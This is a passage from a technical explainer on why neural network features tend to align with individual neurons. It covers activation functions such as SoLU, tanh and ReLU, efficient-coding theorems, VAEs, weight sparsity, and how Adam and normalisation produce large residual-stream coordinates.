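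With an elementwise activation function, the same rewriting would generally change the network's output. Bird calls the units of an isotropic network "deindividuated" and argues that individual neurons are a consequence of the activation function's symmetry. To make the units easier to interpret, Bird suggests choosing the axes after training with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions whose activity is statistically independent.

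### A function designed to favour single neurons

Bird's functions test where activity gathers, but an earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic came closer to testing whether neurons have recognisable meanings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed an activation function to discourage features from spreading across neurons, and trained language models with it. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each input by a weight that depends on all the inputs to the layer:

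SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)).

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2), for example, have the same length. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on a single neuron keeps almost all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it.

SoLU made neurons look easier to interpret, but the models that used it performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm after SoLU raised performance to about the level of standard GELU models across a range of sizes.

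Some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each of five standard models and 60 from each of the matching SoLU models, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. The models had between 1 and 64 layers, and the largest had about 50 billion parameters. For each neuron, a researcher spent one or two minutes reading passages that activated it strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

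The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in the models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes, but they did not establish the cause. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share was about halfway between those of the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU may not account for the whole increase.

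LayerNorm complicates the result in another way. It rescales a vector according to the spread of its values, so it can enlarge a vector that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this allowed features spread over many neurons to be "smuggled through" at low strength, so SoLU may have made some features easier to see while hiding others.

The rescaling also cancels the sum in SoLU's denominator, so the rest of the model would work the same way if each neuron computed xᵢe^(xᵢ). But the researchers inspected activations before LayerNorm, where the denominator still affects which passages rank highest. A neuron scores highly there only if few others in the layer have comparable inputs, which could favour passages with a single clear theme. Part of the rise from 35% to 60% could therefore come from the denominator's effect on which passages rank highest, rather than from features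 aligning better with neurons.

In a later note, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their measure for a related reason. A neuron may respond to one thing when strongly active and to several others when weakly active, and the examples that activate it most show only the first. They recommend examining the full range of activations, as Bricken and colleagues later did. The experiment shows that an activation function can change how interpretable a neuron's strongest activations look, but not that the neuron has only one meaning.

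### Why tanh and ReLU neurons learn different things

Both tanh and ReLU single out the neuron axes, but they can lead neurons to learn different things. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) studied this in networks with one hidden layer. In the simplest task, the inputs formed four random clusters, and the network had to give one label to two of them and another label to the other two.

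Both kinds of network learned the task. The tanh networks' hidden layers came to reflect mainly the labels, while the ReLU networks' hidden layers preserved more of the differences between clusters with the same label. Over the course of training, the researchers became more successful at reading off a different grouping of the clusters from the hidden layer with ReLU and less successful with tanh.

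The explanation lies in the slope of each function. Training changes a neuron's input weights w by

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is an input, f′ is the slope of the activation function, and εᵢ combines the network's error on that input with the neuron's output weight. Suppose two inputs share a label and have equal positive values of ε, and that a neuron's weighted sum is 2 for the first and −0.5 for the second:

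| Activation function | Slope for the first input | Slope for the second input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The ReLU neuron learns only from the input that already activates it, so its initial preference for that input grows. The tanh neuron learns mostly from the other input, which evens out its responses to the two. ReLU neurons can therefore specialise in different clusters, depending on their random starting weights, while tanh neurons tend to respond to the label that the clusters share.

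To check this explanation, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, so that it levelled off on both sides. The networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. They also trained image classifiers, including the standard 18-layer network ResNet-18, on two collections of photographs. Tanh and ReLU differed in the same direction as before, although the size of the difference varied.

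Alleman and colleagues describe the tanh representations as more "disentangled", but they don't mean that each factor has its own neuron. One of their measures, the parallelism score, measures whether changing one factor moves the hidden layer in the same direction regardless of the other factors' values. Another compares the hidden layer with the labels through the matrix ZᵀZ, where each column of Z is the layer's response to one input. Applying a rotation matrix O to the layer changes neither measure, because rotation preserves angles and (OZ)ᵀ(OZ) = ZᵀZ. Both scores can therefore be high even if every neuron mixes several factors.

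They also analysed single neurons in a version of the task with two labels, where the four clusters had the label pairs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Roughly half the ReLU neurons each came to respond mainly to one cluster. The tanh neurons did not specialise in this way, although the tanh networks were more disentangled by the geometric measures. Even the specialised ReLU neurons did not represent one label each, because a neuron that responds only to the (1, 1) cluster represents a combination of both labels.

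## The view that economical coding gives each factor its own neuron

The symmetry argument left open why training would put features on the neuron axes when other arrangements compute the same function. One possible reason comes from neuroscience. Brain cells use energy to fire, so according to the efficient coding hypothesis, brains represent what they need with as little activity as possible. Firing rates also can't be negative. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that under certain conditions, minimizing energy use while keeping firing rates nonnegative is enough to give each factor its own neuron.

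### The theorem

A factor is something that varies from one input to the next, such as an object's size or colour. The theorem concerns k independent factors e₁, …, eₖ. Each has mean 0 and variance σ², and ranges from −a to a. The layer's activations are a linear function of the factors, z = Me + b, where M holds the weights and b the offsets. There are two constraints:

- No activation is ever negative.
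- The variances of all the neurons add up to a fixed number C. Otherwise the cheapest layer would be a silent one.

The quantity to minimize is the average of z₁² + … + zₙ². Whittington and colleagues proved that in every code that reaches the minimum, each row of M has at most one nonzero entry, so each neuron responds to at most one factor. Several neurons may still respond to the same factor.

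The proof relies on the fact that a neuron's mean squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean. The variances add up to C whatever the code, so only the means can differ. Since the factors have mean 0, neuron j's mean is its offset bⱼ, which must be large enough to keep the neuron from going negative in the worst case. The factors are independent, so their worst values can occur together, and the smallest possible offset is a(|Mⱼ₁| + … + |Mⱼₖ|). Squaring this and adding up the neurons gives

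cost = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² × (the sum of |Mⱼₗ||Mⱼₘ| over all neurons j and all l ≠ m).

The first term is fixed. The second is zero only if no neuron has two nonzero weights.

Suppose two factors, x₁ and x₂, are each uniform on [−1, 1], which gives each a variance of 1/3. If each factor has its own neuron, each neuron needs an offset of 1 and has a mean squared activity of 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. If the neurons instead mix the factors at 45 degrees, as (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the variances are still 1/3. But each mixture can fall to −√2, so each neuron needs an offset of √2 and has a mean squared activity of 1/3 + 2 = 7/3.

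Both constraints on activity are necessary. If activations could be negative, neither code would need an offset, and the penalty for every neuron would be 1/3. Without a penalty on activity, the larger offset wouldn't matter.

In a second theorem, the layer receives only a mixture of the factors, x = De, and a linear readout must reproduce x exactly. If the columns of D are perpendicular and equally long, and the squared readout weights have a fixed sum, the most economical linear codes again have one factor per neuron. A random D with many more rows than columns approximately satisfies the condition on D.

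### Range matters more than independence

The proof uses independence to show that the factors can reach their worst values together. This fails if the two factors are uniform over the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, where one can be extreme only when the other is near zero. The factors are still uncorrelated, and each now has variance 1/6. A separate neuron needs an offset of 1 as before, but a mixed neuron's sum never falls below −1/√2.

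| Possible values | Code | Variance | Offset | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | Separate | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Whole square | Mixed | 1/3 | 1.41 | 7/3 |
| Diamond | Separate | 1/6 | 1 | 7/6 |
| Diamond | Mixed | 1/6 | 0.71 | 2/3 |

The mixed code is now cheaper. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when this happens for linear autoencoders that have more neurons than factors. For uncorrelated factors with mean 0, separate neurons are best if every mixture w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ satisfies

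(lowest value of the mixture)² > (w₁ × lowest x₁)² + … + (wₖ × lowest xₖ)².

With w₁ = w₂ = 0.71, the left side is 2 for the square and 0.5 for the diamond, and the right side is 1 for both. Another term accounts for correlations between factors.

We can also state the condition geometrically. If two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1, separate neurons are best when the region spanned by the data encloses the circle of radius 1. We can cut equal triangles off all four corners of the square of possible values, removing up to about 17% of its area in total, before the cuts reach the circle and mixing the factors becomes as economical as separating them.

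Correlation between factors therefore matters less than whether their extreme combinations occur at all. Fur and grass may appear together in most photographs, but separate neurons are still the most economical code if the data also include fur without grass, grass without fur, and neither.

Dorrell and colleagues tested this on a network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons. It received a 9 × 9 image with one lit pixel, and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position inside that region ("what"). The training loss penalised squared activity and squared weights. When all 81 combinations occurred, the neurons split into a "what" group and a "where" group. Removing one combination from a corner of the grid had little effect, but removing more from that corner produced mixed neurons, which responded to both factors. Removing combinations along the diagonals did not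 produce mixed neurons, even when this took one from each corner. Repeating some combinations to correlate the two factors caused less mixing than cutting a corner, when the factors were equally dependent statistically in both cases.

They found the same pattern in an autoencoder for three factors and in a network trained on 12,288 computer-generated images with six factors. The image network used a different method, which restricts each hidden unit to ten values and penalises weights heavily, so the pattern doesn't depend on an explicit penalty on activity.

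A simulation based on experiments with rodents distinguishes the effect of correlation from that of range more clearly. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry activity from one time step to the next, to track their own position in a room and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always in one of two places. As the share of rooms with fixed rewards rose, position and displacement became more strongly correlated, but individual neurons encoded both only when every room had fixed rewards.

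The exact theory assumes perfect reconstruction, which gives rare inputs too much influence. In one example, the data were the four corners of a square, and one corner had a probability of 1%. The network kept the factors separate when reconstruction errors were heavily penalized, but with a lighter penalty it mixed them and made errors on the rare corner. So in a network trained on ordinary data, an extreme combination may need to be reasonably common to keep two factors separate.

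The theory also suggests one way researchers might overestimate mixing. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron represented one object. When the researchers analysed the network as though they knew of only two objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

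### Networks with several layers

Whittington and colleagues tested their theory on networks that the proof doesn't cover. They generated 200,000 inputs by mixing six independent factors, and trained networks to output six random linear combinations of those factors. They then measured how much information each neuron carried about each factor, and scored the neuron by

r = (information about its best factor) / (information about all factors, added up).

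A neuron that carries information about only one factor scores 1, and one that responds equally to all six scores 1/6.

A network with one linear hidden layer of 188 neurons separated the factors only when training combined nonnegative activations, an activity penalty and a weight penalty. With all three, networks with five hidden layers of 180 to 188 ReLU neurons separated the factors in every layer. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers had to undo this nonlinear distortion. The factors stayed mixed in those layers and separated only in the later ones. Autoencoders with ten units in the middle layer also recovered the six factors from 50-dimensional data, including when a random network had mixed the factors nonlinearly.

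Penalising the sum of absolute activations, a common way to encourage sparsity, did not separate the factors. When two factors vary independently and both are usually active, this penalty can favour a mixed code. The penalty did separate categories, only one of which is present at a time. A theorem like the first shows that if all categories are equally common, the most economical nonnegative code with a linear readout uses different neurons for different categories.

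### Where the theorem stops

Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published version of the second theorem. Whittington and colleagues corrected it by adding the assumption that activations are a linear function of the factors, and they showed that the theorem is false without this assumption.

Their counterexample uses four ReLU neurons and two factors uniform on [−1, 1]. The neurons encode the positive and negative parts of two mixtures, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. For x = (1, 0.5), the mixtures are 1.06 and 0.35, and the activations are (1.06, 0.35, 0, 0). No offset is necessary, because a second neuron represents each mixture when it is negative. The layer's summed squared activation averages 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total of squared readout weights. No nonnegative code with the same total of squared readout weights has a lower average.

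Without mixing, separate neurons for the positive and negative parts of x₁ and x₂ give (1, 0.5, 0, 0) for the same input. The squares add up to 1.25 in both cases, because rotating the factors doesn't change their length. The average energy is therefore 2/3 at every angle, and minimising it no longer favours any set of axes. Since ReLU layers can use such codes, the theorem can't explain why the deep ReLU networks separated their factors, and the evidence for those networks comes from the simulations.

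The trick is less useful for features that are usually absent. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, studied the cheapest nonnegative code for a single variable I that is never negative. Splitting it between a neuron that rises with I and one that falls with it saves activity unless

probability that I = 0 > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²).

If a feature is uniform between 0 and 1 whenever it is present, a single kind of neuron is best once the feature is absent from more than 3/7 of inputs (about 43%). Many features that interest interpretability researchers are absent far more often than that.

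With two such features, separate neurons again have an advantage over the rotated code. If the strengths of fur and grass are never negative, they need only two neurons and no offsets. After a 45-degree rotation, fur plus grass needs one neuron, but fur minus grass needs two because it can have either sign. The penalty on activity is the same for both codes, but the squared readout weights add up to 3 for the rotated code and 2 for separate neurons.

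Dorrell, Latham and Whittington also proved a more general result about nonnegative codes. If the neurons' responses differ enough, every rotation except a reordering makes some activation negative, so all optimal codes contain the same neurons in a different order. Single neurons therefore have a definite role in an optimal code even when nobody knows the underlying factors, though people may not be able to recognise what the neurons represent. The theory generally assumes more neurons than data points, which is far from true of large language models.

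### What fixes the axes in a variational autoencoder

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) had already proved, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that no method can recover the factors from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if the strengths of fur and grass are independent and follow the same bell curve, rotating the data by any angle leaves their distribution unchanged. Such a round cloud of data has the same lowest value in every direction, so separate and mixed neurons would need equal offsets. The energy theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the factors have a limited range.

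The variational autoencoder (VAE) often finds recognisable factors despite this, and for some time it was unclear why. Its encoder describes each input by a few latent values, each with a mean and a noise level. The decoder reconstructs the input from the means plus random noise. The training loss includes a penalty that grows as the means move away from 0 and the noise levels move away from 1.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to a simplification: the encoder adds noise to each latent value independently, using a diagonal covariance matrix. They showed that this pushes the decoder towards responding to different latent values in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) similarly finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them.

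Suppose brightness changes an image three times as much as tilt does, and in a perpendicular direction. Noise in the brightness value then adds nine times as much squared error, so the best code has little noise in brightness and more in tilt. The encoder can arrange this if each factor has its own latent value. If both latent values are 45-degree blends, each has the same squared effect on the image, (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the encoder can't protect brightness without also protecting tilt. In a simple version with a linear decoder and squared error, the part of the loss that depends on the axes is

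- ½ ln(1 + 9) + ½ ln(1 + 1) = 1.50 for separate factors
- ½ ln(1 + 5) + ½ ln(1 + 5) = 1.79 for blends.

If both factors changed the image equally, the two totals would be the same and the axes would be free to rotate. So the noise can fix the axes of a layer with no activation function, but it does so according to how strongly each direction affects the output. Whether those directions match recognisable factors depends on the data.

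Whittington and colleagues combined the two mechanisms by using ReLU to keep the latent means nonnegative. They trained VAEs with ten latent values on Shapes3D, an image dataset with six known factors. Disentanglement scores rose with the strength of the weight penalty and were generally higher than those of the β-VAE, a standard method that strengthens the penalty on the latent values. Adding ReLU to the β-VAE also raised its scores.

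### Holding several items at once

Another argument for selective neurons concerns memory rather than energy. Suppose four units represent dog as (1, 1, 0, 0), cat as (0, 0, 1, 1), horse as (1, 0, 1, 0) and cow as (0, 1, 0, 1). Each pattern is clear on its own, but if the network holds dog and cat together by adding their patterns, it gets (1, 1, 1, 1), which is also the sum of horse and cow. Psychologists call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. Here "superposition" means adding the patterns of several items, not storing more features than there are neurons.

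The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2014) argued that some brain cells are so selective because the brain needs to avoid this ambiguity. They trained recurrent networks to hold several words at once in the same units, and found units that responded selectively to single letters or words. More of these units appeared when the networks had to hold more words.

Giving each item its own unit solves the problem, because dog and cat then activate two units that no other pair does. Some mixed codes, in which each unit takes part in several patterns, also solve it. The four patterns above are ambiguous because dog + cat = horse + cow. If no pattern were a weighted sum of the others, every combination would have a different total. This is impossible with more items than units, but sparse patterns can still make confusion rare.

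### Sparse weights

Limiting the number of connections favours single neurons more directly. If each neuron in a two-neuron layer responds to one feature, the weight matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), with two nonzero entries. After the 37-degree rotation, the rows are (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and all four entries are nonzero. A limit on nonzero weights therefore rules out most rotations, even without an activation function.

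In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied such a limit to transformers trained on Python code. After each training update, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each location, so the results don't isolate the effect of sparse weights.

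For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task with all the others held at their average values. A channel is a single coordinate of the residual stream or of a vector inside an attention layer. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

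One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used two MLP neurons, one that was active at either kind of mark and another that was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two attention channels they fed had only 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit used 9.

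Sparser weights also raised the kurtosis of the residual stream's activations, although the stream has no activation function to single out its coordinates. In a circuit that counted nested brackets, one residual channel stored the depth of the list.

Some concepts were still spread over several neurons or channels that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple, and some of the parts they interpreted had other meanings elsewhere in the training data. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), presents evidence that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

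Whittington and colleagues, by contrast, found that sparse weights didn't separate the factors in their small networks. The tasks may explain the difference. Each output of their networks depended on all six factors, so even a neuron for a single factor needed a connection to every output. Closing a quotation mark in code depends on only a few properties of the text.

### How much of this exists in ordinary training

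Developers don't train large language models with 99.9% of their weights set to zero. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The economical-coding view must therefore rely on weaker pressures to explain ordinary networks.

Dorrell and colleagues point out that ReLU and weight decay closely resemble two of their constraints, nonnegative activity and the weight cost. But in their proof, only the activity cost favours single factors over mixtures. If each factor's encoding has a fixed size, any set of perpendicular directions minimises the weight cost. In the two-neuron example, the squared weights add up to 2 both before the rotation and after it (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.64). Weight decay can therefore make the directions perpendicular, as the argument from ReLU required, but it cannot ensure that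 no feature lowers any neuron's sum.

Even whether factors are encoded in perpendicular directions depends on the data. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington showed that if two factors already overlap in the input, the weight cost encourages them to overlap in the hidden layer too. This can make mixing optimal where it otherwise wouldn't be, or the reverse.

Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that explicit activity penalties are less common in machine learning than weight penalties. VAEs have a built-in activity penalty, but most networks don't. This is a serious gap in the theory, because their one-layer networks left the factors mixed when the activity penalty was removed, even with the other two constraints in place. The theory therefore explains why it would be economical for each neuron in an ordinary ReLU classifier to represent one factor, but not why training would produce such neurons.

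Current language models are even further from the theory's assumptions. Their gated neurons can take negative values, so a neuron that mixes two factors doesn't need a larger offset. They also probably represent more features than they have neurons, whereas the theorems require at least one neuron per factor.

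## The view that the optimiser and chance in training shape the axes

Ordinary training doesn't penalise activity, so economical coding can't fully explain why features line up with neurons. The optimiser can also favour certain axes, even where the architecture treats all directions alike, and the network's random starting weights can determine which features end up sharing a neuron.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

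Gradient descent changes the weights w by subtracting the gradient g, multiplied by a small learning rate η. If we rotate the space of weights with a matrix R, the gradient becomes Rg, and the new weights are

Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg).

Training therefore follows the same path as before, only rotated, so gradient descent is rotation-equivariant. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from random batches of data. It also holds with momentum, a running average of past gradients.

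Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its gradient, and v, the average of its squared gradient. It changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so every weight moves by about η, however large or small its gradient is.

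Suppose two weights have the gradient (2, 1). Leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign, gradient descent takes the step (2, 1) and Adam takes the step (1, 1). If we first rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.71, 2.12), which Adam again turns into (1, 1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0). The rotation changed Adam's step, whereas gradient descent would still have taken the step (2, 1).

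Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that if weights are only reordered or flipped in sign, Adam's updates are reordered or flipped to match. These are also the changes that can be made to a tanh layer without altering what the network computes. In a transformer, every weight that writes to the residual stream writes to one particular coordinate, so Adam can treat those coordinates differently from other directions even though the architecture doesn't.

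Maes and colleagues tested how much the Adam optimiser benefits from the usual axes. They rotated each gradient, let Adam compute its update, and then rotated the update back. A random rotation of all the weights together slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16% and of a small image transformer by 96%, but had little effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Rotations that mixed only weights leading into the same neuron did no significant harm. GPT-2 trained faster with rotations based on the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient than with the usual axes.

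### Tracing the large coordinates in the residual stream

The residual stream is a good place to look for the optimiser's influence, because it has no activation function that would make its coordinates special. Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the cause in their 200-million-parameter model, counting any value with a size above 6 as an outlier.

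Their kurtosis test doesn't depend on such a threshold. For a vector whose coordinates average zero,

kurtosis = (average of x⁴) / (average of x²)².

The kurtosis is 1 if all 1,280 coordinates have the same size, and about 1,280 if one is large and the rest are zero. Randomly oriented features would give about 3, because the coordinates of each feature look like independent draws from a Gaussian, and a sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues calculated the kurtosis for each token's vector and averaged the results.

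Replacing LayerNorm with an axis-independent form of RMSNorm did not lower the kurtosis. LayerNorm was a possible cause because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. The replacement divides the whole vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies it by a single learned number.

Another possible explanation was numerical precision. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping its large features on separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream of the trained model and adjusted every matrix to match. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, changed much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

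They then trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer multiplied what it read from the stream by the same rotation R and what it wrote by Rᵀ. The rotations cancel when one layer reads another's output, since RRᵀy = y, so apart from rounding, the layers should learn exactly as they would in an ordinary model, even though the stream uses different coordinates. The stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3, but the layers' own coordinates had tails about as heavy as in the ordinary model. If rounding errors in the stream had caused the alignment, the large values should have appeared on the stream's coordinates instead.

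The second model used a different rotation for every read and write, so no two layers shared the same coordinates. The stream's kurtosis was again almost exactly 3, and the vectors entering the MLP layers had only slightly heavy tails. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the large coordinates emerge mainly when all the layers work in the same basis. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so aligning large values with the coordinates seems to be a side effect of training rather than something the network needs. The researchers considered Adam the most likely cause but didn't test another optimiser.

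### Training without Adam's axes

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *From Attention to Activation*, using 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 with a single normalisation scale. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
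| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp scales each weight's step as Adam does, but doesn't average the gradients. Both SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. The SGD model with momentum still had a low kurtosis although it predicted text better than the Adam model, so poor learning can't explain the difference. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, kurtosis rises above 100 with Adam but stays near 3 when SGD with momentum reaches the same loss.

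Kaul and colleagues designed an optimiser, OrthoAdam, that multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's running averages and step in the rotated space, and rotates the step back. In the example with two weights, a rotation by 45 degrees would make OrthoAdam's first step (1.41, 0). It keeps a separate step size for each axis, as Adam does, but the axes no longer coincide with individual weights. OrthoAdam is a more direct test than SGD because the model still learns about as fast as with Adam.

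Kaul and colleagues' best-known result combines OrthoAdam with a change to attention. An attention head normally uses a function called softmax to divide its attention among tokens in shares that add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In that case, many heads put their attention on the first token. The modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so a head can give little attention to every token. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 and the other tokens' from 352 to 3.0, without hurting performance.

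A longer run of the 130-million-parameter model separates the effects of the two changes:

| Optimiser | Softmax | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Ordinary | 515 | 142 |
| Adam | Modified | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | 446 | 20 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | 10 | 7 |

For most tokens, the optimiser accounts for nearly all the reduction. The first token needs both changes, so OrthoAdam alone does not explain the whole fall from 1,657 to 3.1.

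### Normalisation also matters

When Kaul and colleagues gave RMSNorm a separate learned scale for each coordinate, OrthoAdam no longer reduced kurtosis, which was 381 with OrthoAdam and 230 with Adam in the same kind of model. Elhage and colleagues had found large coordinates with Adam even after removing those scales. These results suggest that Adam and per-coordinate scales can each produce large coordinates without the other.

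Experiments with Muon, a newer optimiser, also support this view. Muon computes a momentum matrix for each weight matrix and sets its nonzero singular values to 1. Rotating the momentum matrix rotates the result in the same way. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, combined Muon with a single normalisation scale and an extra learned matrix after the embeddings. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of only 0.04. But Muon didn't achieve this alone. In shorter training runs listed in their code repository, *Outlier Safe Pre Training* (2025), the excess kurtosis was about 1,819 with Adam and still 361 when they changed only the optimiser.

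He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, varied the architecture and the optimiser separately. Large coordinates emerged with every kind of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned scales at all. They then built a transformer block without the standard normalisation layers, using other methods to keep training stable. They also tried SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated space that it derives from the gradients and updates during training. For models with 125 million parameters, the average kurtosis was:

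| Transformer block | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Without standard normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 |

AdamW is Adam with a modified form of weight decay. Each change reduced the kurtosis, and combining them reduced it most. He et al. attribute the extreme values in language models to an interaction between normalisation and optimisers that give each weight its own step size. Lowering the learning rate or raising ε in Adam's formula also reduced the kurtosis. A larger ε makes the step sizes more alike, particularly for weights with small gradients.

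None of this fully explains how Adam enlarges particular coordinates. In the two-weight example, Adam's steps depend on the axes, but its first step was (1, 1), which points along a diagonal. He and colleagues traced the growth in kurtosis mainly to terms in the update that involve higher powers of the learning rate. They present this as a mechanism consistent with their experiments, and note that no mathematical theory predicts the growth in practice.

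Newer models may have different patterns of large coordinates as developers change optimisers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers have adopted Muon, but *MUON+* (2026) describes Adam and AdamW as still dominant.

### Large coordinates are not concept neurons

Large values on fixed coordinates of the residual stream are not evidence that each neuron represents one concept, because these coordinates are not neurons and can have large values without representing any recognisable property of the input.

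Kurtosis can't distinguish these cases. Suppose each of 1,280 coordinates represents one feature and any input contains five of them, all equally strong. The kurtosis of each activation vector is about 256. If one coordinate is instead large for every input, whatever the text is about, the kurtosis can approach 1,280, so the vectors whose coordinates each represent one feature would have the lower kurtosis.

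He and colleagues use a version of kurtosis that first measures each coordinate's typical size over many inputs. If the 1,280 features in the example are equally common, their coordinates all have the same typical size and the measure gives its lowest possible value, 1. It would therefore fail to detect a perfect match between coordinates and concepts. The measure still suits their purpose, which is to find coordinates that make models hard to run at low numerical precision.

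The large coordinates also tend to be the same ones whatever the input. Kaul and colleagues took this as a sign that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimiser and don't correspond to meaningful features. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, agree that they don't carry information about particular inputs, but argue that they help control the size of the other coordinates.

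For example, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, because its root-mean-square size is 1. In the vector (1, 1, 1, 7), the large coordinate raises the root-mean-square size to about 3.6, so normalising shrinks the vector to (0.28, 0.28, 0.28, 1.94). If the large coordinate's learned scale is 0.006, a value Qiu and colleagues observed, that coordinate contributes only about 0.01 to the next layer.

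Qiu and colleagues tested this explanation on models with 2 billion parameters. Training failed when they capped values in the residual stream at 100, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. In a model whose attention layers already had learned gates, they added another gate after each normalisation layer. The largest value fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell slightly. The model apparently relied less on large coordinates to rescale its activations once the added gates let it do so directly.

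This is compatible with the normal performance of the rotated models. A rotation can spread one large value over many coordinates, but it doesn't change the vector's length, so RMSNorm still shrinks the other features by the same amount. Capping the value shortens the vector. The large component needs to lie on an axis only if the network uses a separate scale for each coordinate to suppress it afterwards. That could explain why per-coordinate scales brought the large values back in Kaul and colleagues' experiment, although they didn't test this.

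### Nine optimisers and a hidden rotation

Adam can also affect which solution a network learns where its coordinates are interchangeable. Singh studied this in models that store a matrix as a product W = UVᵀ. For any rotation Q, replacing U with UQ and V with VQ leaves the product unchanged:

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ.

The loss is therefore the same for every choice of Q. An optimiser that respects this symmetry will learn the same W whichever version it starts from. Singh shows that an optimiser that uses only the current gradient G respects the symmetry exactly when its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. The rotation turns G into GQ but leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so the update becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ and rotates with the weights.

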